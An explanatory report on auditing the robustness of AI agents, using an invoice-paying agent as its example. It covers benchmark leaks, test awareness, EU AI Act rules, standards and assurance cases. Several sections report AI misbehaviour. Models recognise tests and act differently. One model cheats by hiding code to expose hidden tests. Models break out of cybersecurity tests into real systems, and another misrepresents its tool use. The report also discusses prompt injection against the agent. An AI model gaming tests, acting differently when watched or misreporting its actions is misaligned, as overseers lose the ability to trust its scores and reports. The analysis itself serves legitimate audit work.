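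Questioning a model in this way can prove that it has seen some of the test, but not how much the leak raised its score. A model may also have learned from the answers even if questioning reveals nothing.

OpenAI also had engineers review 138 problems that an older model often failed, and 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had serious faults. Some tests required a function name that appears nowhere in the bug report, and others checked features nobody had asked for. If the faulty problems can't be solved honestly, a score above about 84% would suggest a leak. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

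OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning revealed fewer and milder leaks. After a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's problems were broken too. Privately written tests are a better remedy, but they are expensive and work only while they stay private. The wholesaler's invoices have presumably never been on the web. The wholesaler could still spoil its test by adjusting the agent's instructions until the agent handles those particular invoices correctly, or by sending the invoices to a vendor that trains on customers' data.

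### Recognition of being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model may recognise a test from details such as an invoice from "Muster GmbH" for a round sum, in a mailbox that contains no newsletters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to measure this ability: asking the model, searching its written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test", and training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal values.

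The three methods can give conflicting results. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute on two successive versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of runs in which the model mentioned being tested unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so the written reasoning alone would have suggested that the problem was shrinking.

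Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar mismatch in six open-weight models. At its best layer, each model's probe ranked a test prompt as more test-like than a real user's message over 70% of the time. Yet a judge found that at least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign of recognising a test, and the probe hardly predicted which replies did.

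Published rates of test awareness are hard to compare because some count a model's remarks about being tested and others are based on its internal values. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models. *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, uses the model's internal values and puts test awareness at about 29% of audit conversations. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked on being tested.

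Probes can't yet reliably detect when a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it in its reasoning. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add the sign § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict from the model's internal values whether the sign would appear, using ten probes and two other kinds of method. None worked reliably, even though the model reacted mostly to obvious cues such as exam questions.

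### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Models that remark on being tested refuse more requests and get higher safety scores, according to studies cited in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026). This correlation doesn't show that recognising a test causes the refusals. A blatant request for help with a crime looks both dangerous and like a test, so a model may remark that it is being tested but refuse because of the danger.

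Experiments that alter the model are better evidence of whether recognising a test changes its behaviour. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the internal signals of this recognition in Opus 4.6 modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, chiefly cooperation with harmful instructions, and had limited effects elsewhere. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results are still ambiguous, because noticing that a situation looks staged may be part of how a model detects misuse by real people. If so, suppressing that ability would make the model behave worse in use as well.

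Other studies found little effect. Donnelly and colleagues cite one in which adding remarks about being tested to models' reasoning, or removing them, barely changed the answers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites another in which the rate of complying with requests differed between conditions by more than one percentage point for only 5 of 25 models.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* offers a partial explanation. Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it took a request as a test of its abilities than when it took the request as a test of its limits. Averaging over both kinds of recognition could hide two large effects.

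The effect seems real for some models and some tests, but nobody has a correction factor that an auditor could apply to a score. Most of the experiments also concern harmful requests, so they are a poor guide to how an agent handles routine work such as processing invoices.

Testers can try to remove the cues that reveal a test. In the staged scenarios studied in *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, whether the model recognised the test depended on how plausible the task was, and recognition disappeared when the researchers deleted instructions that asked the model to reflect on its own thinking. A more thorough remedy, described in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), is to take recent real conversations, delete the old model's last reply and have the new model write another. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these replayed conversations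 as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly 100% of traditional benchmark tasks. OpenAI used the method to forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst were off by a factor of about ten.

Outsiders can't see a vendor's conversations, but forecasts based on 100,000 public conversations were still usable, though less accurate. The wholesaler could replay last month's e-mails against a copy of its payment system. This method misses failures too rare to appear in the replayed sample, and it can't show how the system would handle new frauds that appear later.

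### Exploited scoring

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

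| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The first may be too low, since a model that cheated on a task might also have solved it without cheating. The last credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating runs removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

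The first rule is clearly right for the wholesaler, because an agent that breaks the rules when handling invoices has failed to do what the wholesaler wants. Detecting such failures is harder. For example, if the answer key is in the same test database as the supplier records, the agent may find it with its lookup tool and get a perfect score. The tester should store the key where the agent can't reach it, take results from the bank's log, and read a sample of complete runs, especially surprisingly good ones.

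These checks catch only the cheating that testers recognise. METR warns that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it may have learned to avoid detection. There is also little reason to expect longer reasoning to stop models from cheating. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models exploited tests slightly more often when they reasoned for longer, though the effect varied a lot between models.

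### Faulty isolation

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models in cybersecurity tests had broken into real organisations' systems. The test environments should have been cut off from the outside world. Besides causing harm, such a breach means the test didn't run under its stated conditions, so the score may reflect outside help. The agent's behaviour is also hard to interpret. If it attacks what it takes for a practice target, that doesn't show what it would do to a company it knows to be real. An agent that does no damage in a sealed environment may have had no opportunity to do any.

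Not every leak distorts the score much. In a revised report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes 11 answers that the model had reached by unintended routes on BrowseComp, a test of web research. The effect on the score could be known only by running those questions again with the routes blocked. The model still got eight of the 11 right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Testers should try to break out of the environment themselves before the test, and log every outside connection during it. But complete isolation makes the test less realistic, since the invoice agent's job is to use a real bank. One compromise is to simulate the tools, as OpenAI did with 120,000 runs of coding agents used by its own staff. A second language model generated the tools' responses, with access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time and a database of earlier tool results. At first a classifier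 could easily tell the simulated runs from real ones. With these aids, it mistook simulated runs for real ones 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it was guessing. Someone still has to think of the awkward cases a simulated bank should include, such as a transfer that goes through although the confirmation never arrives.

### A thousand runs from twenty templates

Suppose the wholesaler tests 1,000 invoices and the agent fails on none. If the runs are independent, the failure rate is below 0.3% at 95% confidence. Now suppose the tester made the invoices from 20 templates, changing only names and amounts, and the template alone determines whether the agent succeeds. The test then contains only 20 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 13.9%.

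Most tests fall between these extremes. Let *q* be the average failure rate, *V* the variance of the failure rate between templates, and *m* the number of runs per template. The number of independent runs that would carry the same information is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{V}{q(1-q)}.$$

If the agent never fails on 18 templates and fails 20% of the time on the other two, *q* is 2% and *V* is 0.0036, so *ρ* is about 0.18. With 50 runs per template, the 1,000 runs give about as much information as 100 independent runs. The standard error of the failure rate is 1.4 percentage points, but a tester who treated all the runs as independent would report 0.44.

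The remedy is to use more templates with fewer runs each. At the same *ρ*, 500 templates with two runs each would be worth about 845 independent runs. This helps less if one person or one language model wrote all 500, because the templates may share the same habits and omissions. The formula treats the templates as a random sample of those in use, so if the wholesaler has exactly 20 suppliers and tests every supplier's real template, the calculation is too pessimistic for those suppliers.

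### Changes after the test

Owotogbe and colleagues note that robustness evidence can go out of date when the data, the model or the operating conditions change. The practitioners they surveyed asked for one requirement that the literature had missed, about components that somebody else controls. A rented language model is an obvious example. How much evidence a change destroys depends on what the evidence was about:

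| Change | Failure rate from sampled runs | Failed attacks | Proof about the payment check |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Void | Void | Stands |
| Edited instructions | Void | Void | Stands |
| New tool | Void | Void | Stands if every payment still passes through the check |
| New mix of suppliers | Void, unless the shift has a known limit | Mostly stand | Stands |
| New code in the payment check | Void | Void | Void |

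"Void" means that the old result no longer supports the claim at its stated confidence. A small edit to the instructions probably changes little, but the tester needs new runs to confirm it. Successful attacks are still somewhat useful because the tester can repeat them on the new version in minutes.

Updates can also introduce faults that nobody was testing for. GPT-5.1 often used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. OpenAI says replaying conversations would have revealed this before release. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 with a new model, replay also predicted the new rate much better than the old rate did.

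A published result may not describe the version on sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that several snapshots of a model exist during training, including one without safeguards, and that its results come from the final snapshot with safeguards unless stated otherwise. The wholesaler should record which version it tested and ask the vendor for notice before any change. Repeating the test on a schedule helps to detect unannounced changes. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which proposes a test for gradual change, calls evaluation awareness the blind spot of every such test.

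### What monitoring can replace

Monitoring records what an agent does in actual use, so it doesn't depend on the assumption that tests resemble use. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5, it found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. This figure includes only the attempts that the monitoring recognised.

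For the wholesaler, a daily comparison of the bank's log with the supplier records would catch every payment to an unlisted account. It wouldn't catch a payment to a fraudster whose account somebody had added to the records. That payment might stay hidden until the real supplier complained. Once enough payments have gone through, monitoring could replace the sampled estimate of how often payments go to unlisted accounts.

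At 50,000 payments a year, the wholesaler would need about seven months to collect the roughly 30,000 payments without a failure that would rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If an update had raised the rate to 1 in 1,000, about four wrong payments would go out in the first month, and monitoring would detect them only after the money had left. A month without failures also doesn't show that the system would resist an attack nobody has tried yet. The wholesaler therefore still has to test and attack each new version before letting it move money, and it could hold that version's first payments for a day while a clerk checks them.

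## What laws and certification schemes ask for

The wholesaler would rather buy an agent that someone else has already tested. A vendor might offer a CE mark, an ISO certificate or an auditor's report, but the evidence behind these documents is more about the vendor's procedures than about how the agent handles invoices.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a product-safety law with special duties for "high-risk" uses. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Paying suppliers' invoices probably isn't a high-risk use, so these duties may not help the wholesaler. They would apply if the vendor sold a bank similar technology for deciding who gets loans.

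Article 15 covers robustness. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page contains four main duties:

- The system must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle.
- The provider must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use.
- The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. Backups and fail-safe plans are among the permitted means.
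- The system must resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

This wording would cover both of the invoice agent's main risks. An outdated supplier record is an inconsistency in the environment, and a hijacking e-mail is an attempt to alter outputs, although the list of attacks doesn't include prompt injection by name. But Article 15 is incomplete as a robustness claim, because it names kinds of disturbance without setting limits on their size or number, and requires only that robustness be "appropriate". The article also directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for robustness, which suggests that the legislators knew the existing ones were inadequate.

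The EU AI Act treats deliberate attacks mainly as a matter of cybersecurity, while machine-learning researchers usually count resistance to them as robustness. The "robustness" chapter of a provider's file may therefore not cover attacks. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to connect the legal and technical terms in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

A provider must complete a conformity assessment and obtain the CE marking before selling a high-risk system. For most stand-alone uses, including credit assessment, the provider does the conformity assessment itself, so a system can have the marking without an outside tester ever having seen it.

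A checklist can make this evidence look stronger than it is. The *Article 15* page from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, lists yes-or-no items for demonstrating compliance, including whether the provider has documented accuracy, error rates and limits, and whether it has completed robustness tests under difficult conditions. A provider could truthfully tick the second item after trying ten blurred scans or after hiring a team of attackers for a month.

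### What a harmonised standard adds

EU product laws deliberately leave this kind of detail to standards. The law defines only the essential requirements, and industry experts write voluntary technical standards that specify them (*Making digital regulation work*, 2025). Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements" (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*). This presumption applies only once the standard's reference is in the EU's Official Journal, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

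The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the presumption shifts the burden of proof to the public authorities. A provider that follows the standard doesn't have to defend its choice of method from scratch, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. Shifting the burden adds no evidence about how a system behaves. If a standard requires tests with faulty inputs but none with hostile ones, the presumption doesn't cover hostile inputs.

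The AI Omnibus, a regulation amending the EU's AI Act, gives providers of high-risk systems more time to prepare. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For high-risk systems embedded in products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies.

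### The missing robustness standard

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing the harmonised standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. They accepted the job in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the committee was about to send the Commission a joint draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2.

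By July, Part 2 of the same series had become "Transparency", according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. Two new projects, "Part 4: Accuracy" and "Part 5: Robustness", began on 4 August, according to entries for *AI trustworthiness framework* at DIN, the German standards institute. The committee seems to have split the joint draft. On 28 October a headline on CEN-CENELEC's website described the Act's standards as being in the "final stretch" before publication, but robustness had been a separate project for less than three months.

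Another standard may cover attacks. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft standard on cybersecurity for AI systems, went to CEN's members for comment in May. A provider could then follow the robustness standard in full and still need the cybersecurity standard to address prompt injection.

The committee can also publish a standard before it has dealt with criticism. In CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two bodies announced that a draft with enough support at the public comment stage could skip the final vote, and that they would deal with the comments in the next version. If a reviewer pointed out that the robustness draft has no minimum sample size, the first edition could still come out without one. Providers who followed that edition would still have the presumption of conformity if the Commission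 cited it in the Official Journal.

Until the standards exist, providers have only guidance. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers a robustness guide whose practical recommendations are not legally binding.

### Whether robustness needs sector-specific rules

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that general standards can't do what the Act needs. A provider has to decide which part of the system's performance must stay stable and which disturbances the system must withstand. These choices depend on the use, the data and the type of model. They warn that without more specific rules, providers will choose arbitrarily and comply only superficially.

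Tamponi and colleagues compare two published studies of networks that detect disease in images. In one, researchers attacked a kidney-cancer classifier with six methods, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. The tasks are similar, but the studies report almost entirely different evidence. Tamponi's team concludes that small differences in setting change what robustness means. The comparison supports this less than it seems to, because it shows what two research teams chose to test, and a hospital could reasonably want both tests for either classifier.

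The standard-setters have practical reasons for general wording. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the Joint Research Centre wants a small number of requirements that work across sectors, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary. One set of rules is easier to write and maintain, and a developer whose model serves both banks and hospitals only has to comply once. The brief also calls for rules that are "sufficiently prescriptive and clear", which Tamponi and colleagues consider hardly feasible to combine with such general requirements. They point out that the Commission, in its formal request to the standards bodies, allows specifications for particular sectors and asks for at least a range of technical options, with guidance on choosing among them.

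Their proposal has several layers:

1. General standards set out shared principles and terms.
2. Standards for each field list the relevant disturbances, their causes and ways to reduce them.
3. An online repository, run by the European standards bodies, recommends tests, metrics and benchmarks. Providers can suggest additions and report their experience between official updates.
4. Sandboxes, which are supervised test environments run by national authorities, let providers try a system under realistic conditions.

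The repository is the most useful part for agents, because attacks change faster than committees can respond. It also creates a conflict of interest, because providers could propose tests their own products pass. The contributions would be only informative until the standards bodies adopted them, but somebody would still need the skill and time to try to break each proposed test. The committee has already missed its deadlines, and standards for every field would add to its work.

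The joint draft was meant to partly address the criticism. DIN's entry described its scope as "high-level horizontal requirements" together with a method for adapting them to a particular application. The criticism would still hold if two competent assessors applied that method to the same loan system and chose very different disturbances and pass marks.

*Lost in Vagueness* is right that pass marks and disturbances must vary with use, but sector-neutral wording isn't the only cause of vague evidence. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 lacks a rule on sampling error, though the same rule would work for both X-rays and loans. So would rules requiring the provider to report the version tested and to attack its defences adaptively. The committee could include all of these in a general standard without naming any sector.

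### Certificates for how a vendor works

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation manages its AI. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the competence and conduct of the bodies that audit and certify these management systems, but does not add a test of the product.

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is evidence that a vendor assesses the risks of its AI and reviews its controls, but not that version 3 of its agent pays only listed accounts. The vendor could identify wrong payments as a risk, make an employee responsible for it and review it every quarter, while the agent still failed on 2% of hostile e-mails. The auditor might find nothing wrong, because the procedures were all in place.

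The certificate is still useful because good procedures should make the vendor repeat its tests and warn its customers when it replaces the language model. Tests of the present version can't cover such changes, so the wholesaler needs evidence about the organisation as well as test results.

Under EU law, ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't give a presumption of conformity. ETUC reports that JTC 21 doesn't intend ISO/IEC 42001 to become a harmonised standard and has its own candidate, EN 18286, on quality management for providers. That draft failed to get enough support at the public comment stage in January 2026 and received 1,288 comments. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July. Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 applies to the provider's organisation, so compliance is weak evidence of how often any one system fails.

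### Certificates based on tests

TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, took an early step towards certifying the systems themselves. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) describes its scheme, in which independent auditors check software development, functional requirements, data quality, data protection and ethics. They assign the application one of four criticality levels based on how its decisions could affect people, the environment and organisations.

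In its 2021 form, the scheme covered only low-risk applications of supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known correct answers. This restriction makes the claim much easier to test, because an auditor can draw fresh examples from the same source as the training data and count the errors. The count predicts future performance if new cases come from the same process, an assumption that Winter and colleagues state explicitly. A program that reads account numbers from scanned invoices could fit this scheme, but the complete agent would not, because it acts over several steps and fraudsters choose some of its inputs.

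AIUC-1 is a newer scheme that certifies agents by testing them, which comes closer to what the wholesaler wants to know. A pass would still apply only to the version, tools and attacks tested. A scheme that used only fixed attacks could have certified several of the weak defences against prompt injection.

International committees have also begun work on certifying products. ETUC's February newsletter describes a proposed standard, ISO/IEC 26582, for assessing the "functional correctness" of an AI system, and a newly approved project, ISO/IEC 26200, on testing methods and security for large language models. Correctness under ordinary conditions is accuracy, so a certificate for that alone would not show that a system is robust.

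### Guidance and audits in the United States

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes methods and voluntary guidance but doesn't certify agents. It has a general framework for managing AI risks and, since July 2024, a companion document on generative AI. CAISI, the part of NIST that helped develop the stronger attacks on AgentDojo, advises reporting results separately for each attacker goal. This advice is more specific than anything in Article 15, but vendors don't have to follow it.

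Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors. An independent audit removes one weakness of self-assessment, which is that the developer judges its own work. But the vendor of a rented model may replace it soon after an audit, and the next audit could be almost a year away. The wholesaler could use a registry to learn who the auditor is, but not how hard the auditor tried to make the agent send money to a fraudster.

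### Evidence graded by harm

Aviation and road-vehicle standards require more evidence when a failure could do more harm. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, a program gets a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no safety effect. Level A has 71 objectives, level D has 26 and level E has none. Most objectives concern how the developers specified, built and checked the software, because testing alone can't show that failure rates are as low as aviation requires.

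For cars, ISO 26262 grades each dangerous event by its severity, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and whether the driver could still prevent harm. The wholesaler could grade its agent's mistakes this way. Late payments are frequent but easy to correct, while a transfer to a fraudster may be impossible to recover and so needs the strictest evidence, even if it is rare. The AI Act instead classifies whole uses as high-risk or not, and requires an "appropriate" level of robustness for those that are.

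Aviation's strictest code test also works for the software that checks each payment. At level A, testers must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose the check allows a payment only if the account is on the record, the invoice is unpaid, and the amount is at most €5,000 or a person has approved it. Five tests are enough:

| Account on record | Invoice unpaid | At most €5,000 | Person approved | Expected result |
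|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Pay |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | Block |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Block |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Block |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Pay |

Each of the three blocked cases differs from the first row in one condition, and the last two rows differ only in the approval.

The same code coverage test is almost useless for the language model. Its software runs much the same arithmetic on every input, so a single invoice may exercise nearly all the code without testing the parameters, which hold what the model has learned.

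Car makers distinguish functional safety, which covers faults such as a broken sensor, from the safety of the intended functionality, which covers harm when every part works as designed. A database timeout is the first kind of problem, and a model misreading an unusual invoice is the second. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, found that car standards lagged behind general AI standards in addressing a system's dependence on data and its whole lifecycle. They also warn against approving a general model first and then adapting it to a task. Further training changes the parameters and invalidates earlier proofs, so a vendor that fine-tunes its model for the wholesaler needs new evidence for that version.

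## The evidence an auditor would need

Suppose the vendor of the invoice agent asks an auditor to approve version 3. The vendor can hand over test scores, a report on attempted attacks and a proof about the payment check, but the auditor also needs an explanation of why the wholesaler should let the agent move money. An assurance case gives that explanation as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system holds in a stated setting. Engineers have long written such cases for railways, oil platforms and nuclear plants.

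### Claims, arguments and doubts

An assurance case starts with a top claim, for example that for the next six months version 3 can pay invoices from suppliers on the wholesaler's record with an acceptable risk of loss. This claim is too broad to test, so the writer divides it into smaller claims until each one can be supported by a test result, a proof or an inspection. The writer also gives an argument for why the evidence supports each smaller claim and why the smaller claims together support the top one.

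The weak point is often the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. For example, the evidence might be that an agent made one wrong payment on 4,742 test invoices, and the claim might be that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of next month's invoices will lead to a wrong payment. Getting from that evidence to that claim requires assumptions, such as that next month's invoices will resemble the test invoices, and an audit has to examine those assumptions. A test shows how a system behaved under particular conditions, while an audit, as Owotogbe and colleagues define it, judges whether the evidence is good enough to support the claim.

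Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that would invalidate the case. It may concern the evidence (the answer key was wrong), the reasoning (all the test invoices came from ten suppliers) or the claim itself (a clerk finds a wrong payment in the bank's log). The writer has to answer each defeater with more evidence or record it as a risk that somebody has accepted. If a case lists no remaining doubts, the auditor should suspect that nobody looked for any.

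### A case for the invoice agent

The table divides the top claim into five. All the thresholds, numbers of trials and time limits are invented.

| Claim | Evidence and threshold | Trials | What would defeat it | What remains unshown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments are correct in ordinary use | Complete runs on recent invoices, checked against the bank's log. Wrong payments below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, and at least 90% of payable invoices paid without a clerk | 4,742, with at most one wrong payment | The invoices came from a few suppliers, or the vendor had tuned the agent on them | Performance on suppliers and layouts outside the sample |
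| Tool faults don't cause wrong or repeated payments | Runs with one of six injected faults, such as an outdated record or a transfer whose confirmation never arrives. Below 1 in 100 for each fault, at 95% confidence for all six together | 477 per fault, with no wrong payment | The injected faults were milder than real ones, or never reached the agent | Faults nobody listed, and two faults at once |
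| The model rarely obeys planted instructions | Attacks by people and by an automated search, both with knowledge of the defences and with the payment check switched off. Success in at most 2 of 40 cases for each attacker goal | 5 goals × 40 invoices, up to 150 attempts at each | A new attack does better, or fraudsters can learn something the testers didn't know | Success of stronger or more patient attackers |
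| No transfer breaks the payment rules, whatever the model writes | A proof about the checking software, tests of its conditions and a search for other routes to the bank. No exceptions | Not a sampled claim: five logic tests, and an inspection of every program and login that can order a transfer | A second route to the bank, or two copies of one invoice that pass the check at the same moment | Whether the supplier's record is right |
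| Staff learn of problems and the agent stops safely | Drills with planted errors in a copy of the payment system. An alarm within five minutes, no transfer after the stop, and at most two false alarms a week | 299 drills, with none missed | The alarm goes to someone who has left, or the monitor relies on the same wrong record as the agent | Kinds of error nobody planted |

The tool-fault tests need 477 runs per fault instead of 299 because the team makes six statements at once. If each had a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong could be as high as 30%. To keep that overall chance to at most 5%, the team allows each statement a sixth of the 5%.

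Protection against fraud depends more on the payment limit than on the model's resistance to attack. The limit would stop money from reaching an unlisted account even if every attack on the model succeeded, so two successful attacks in 40 are acceptable. If someone finds a way to reach the bank that bypasses the limit, only the model's resistance prevents fraud, and a 5% success rate for attacks is far too high.

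If an employee adds a fraudster's account to a supplier's record, neither the payment check nor a monitor that relies on that record can detect it. The drills should therefore include altered records, and the monitor needs a separate source of information. For example, whenever a supplier's bank details change, a clerk could call the telephone number that was on file before the change.

### What the auditor can see

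Owotogbe and colleagues use three categories of auditor access from Casper and others (2024), who argue that a rigorous audit requires more than querying the system. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs and observe outputs. White-box access also includes the model's weights and the values it computes between input and output. Outside-the-box access covers code, documentation, data and the developer's internal test results.

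| Access, on its own | Claims the auditor can't settle | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the agent | Payment limit, safe stopping, and tool faults unless the auditor can replace the tools | A thousand blocked transfers don't rule out another route to the bank |
| The language model's weights and internals | All five, although the auditor can attack the model directly | The auditor can run the model but not the agent built around it |
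| Code, data and internal results | Ordinary payments, tool faults, planted instructions | The auditor has to trust the developer's own test results |

Access to the weights helps most in testing the agent against planted instructions, because the auditor can use the model's gradients to design attacks. It may also give clues about whether the model recognises a test. For this agent, though, the code is more useful because it contains the payment limit. An auditor limited to two kinds of access should ask to query the agent and read the code.

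The agent's vendor can show its own code but probably not the weights or training data of the model it rents. Levy and Berger's prototype auditor sorts its results into confirmed findings, reproducible risks, unknowns and checks that don't apply. In one scenario nobody could verify how recent a source was, so the prototype reported that readiness was unknown. In the invoice case, an auditor who can't inspect the payment software should likewise treat the limit as unproven, however well the agent did in other tests.

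### A list of 44 audit requirements

To find out what a robustness audit should include, Owotogbe and colleagues screened 2,890 records from the research literature and kept 74 studies. From these they derived 43 requirements in 16 categories, ranging from data quality and monitoring to the auditor's skills. In July and August 2026, 128 practitioners rated every requirement, and 81% of the ratings expressed agreement. The highest agreement, 88%, was for making audit tools compatible with the audited system's infrastructure. Agreement on independent review was 76%, just above the 75% threshold the researchers had set for strong support.

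The 44th requirement covers components that somebody else controls. The audit must identify these dependencies, assess how their failure or change could affect the system, and state how limited access to them restricts the conclusion. The researchers added this requirement after the survey, based on comments from two practitioners, so nobody has rated it. It may be the most important item on the list for the wholesaler, whose agent depends on a rented model and a bank's software.

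The list helps find gaps. For example, one requirement is to define who decides whether a system may stay in use when nobody can fully resolve a problem. The table for the invoice agent names no such person, so the wholesaler would have to add one.

The ratings are weaker evidence than they look. People can easily agree that an audit should check data quality without settling how much checking is enough or who should pay for it. Only 42 of the 128 respondents reported having done AI robustness auditing or assessment, at least four in five had no more than three years' experience of it, and 57% were under 25. The literature search also required words such as "interview" or "survey", so it may have missed technical work. Deloitte, which sells audits, provided some of the funding but, according to the paper, had no role in the design or analysis. Above all, nobody has yet used the requirements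 in a real audit, so the study can't show whether they help auditors find faults or whether two auditors who follow them would reach the same conclusion.

### Records that an outsider can check

A test result is useful only if the auditor can tell which system produced it. Windmann and colleagues, writing about models that read industrial sensor data, ask developers to store the versions of the data, code and software libraries with every score, along with the seeds that determine random choices. The advice applies here too. A customer that rents a language model often can't fix its random choices, so it should at least store the provider's exact version name and every reply. Windmann and colleagues also recommend splitting data by date, so that information from the test period can't leak into development. For the wholesaler, this means testing on invoices that arrived after the last change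 to the agent's instructions.

A replayable log stores, in order, everything the agent read and did, so that an auditor can reconstruct a payment months later. Running the agent again may not reproduce the original run, because the model may reply differently and the supplier's record may have changed.

A log can mislead even if every part of it is genuine. For example, an agent might state that it found the account in the supplier's record, and somebody might attach a genuine record from another supplier. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, detect such swaps by computing one digital fingerprint from the agent's statement, the passage that supports it, the version of the source and the steps that led there. Their software detected 1,275 of 1,280 substitutions. It detected 99% of the attacks that swapped the statement, whereas a citation with a separately stored log detected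 18%.

The fingerprint can't show that the passage supports the statement. In a separate test, a simple rule based on shared words accepted all 16 statements designed to fool it. Hu and colleagues also assume that the logging software records information accurately, so a vendor that controls it could record false information from the start.

Genuine records can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, cite a register of 3,413 web addresses. Its operator had to exclude 82 of them because the software might have read only part of the page. In 74 of these cases, the software had stopped reading at exactly its size limit. A fingerprint of such a record is correct only for the part that was read. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to show whether the reading finished, what population the record came from,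 and what was left out and why.

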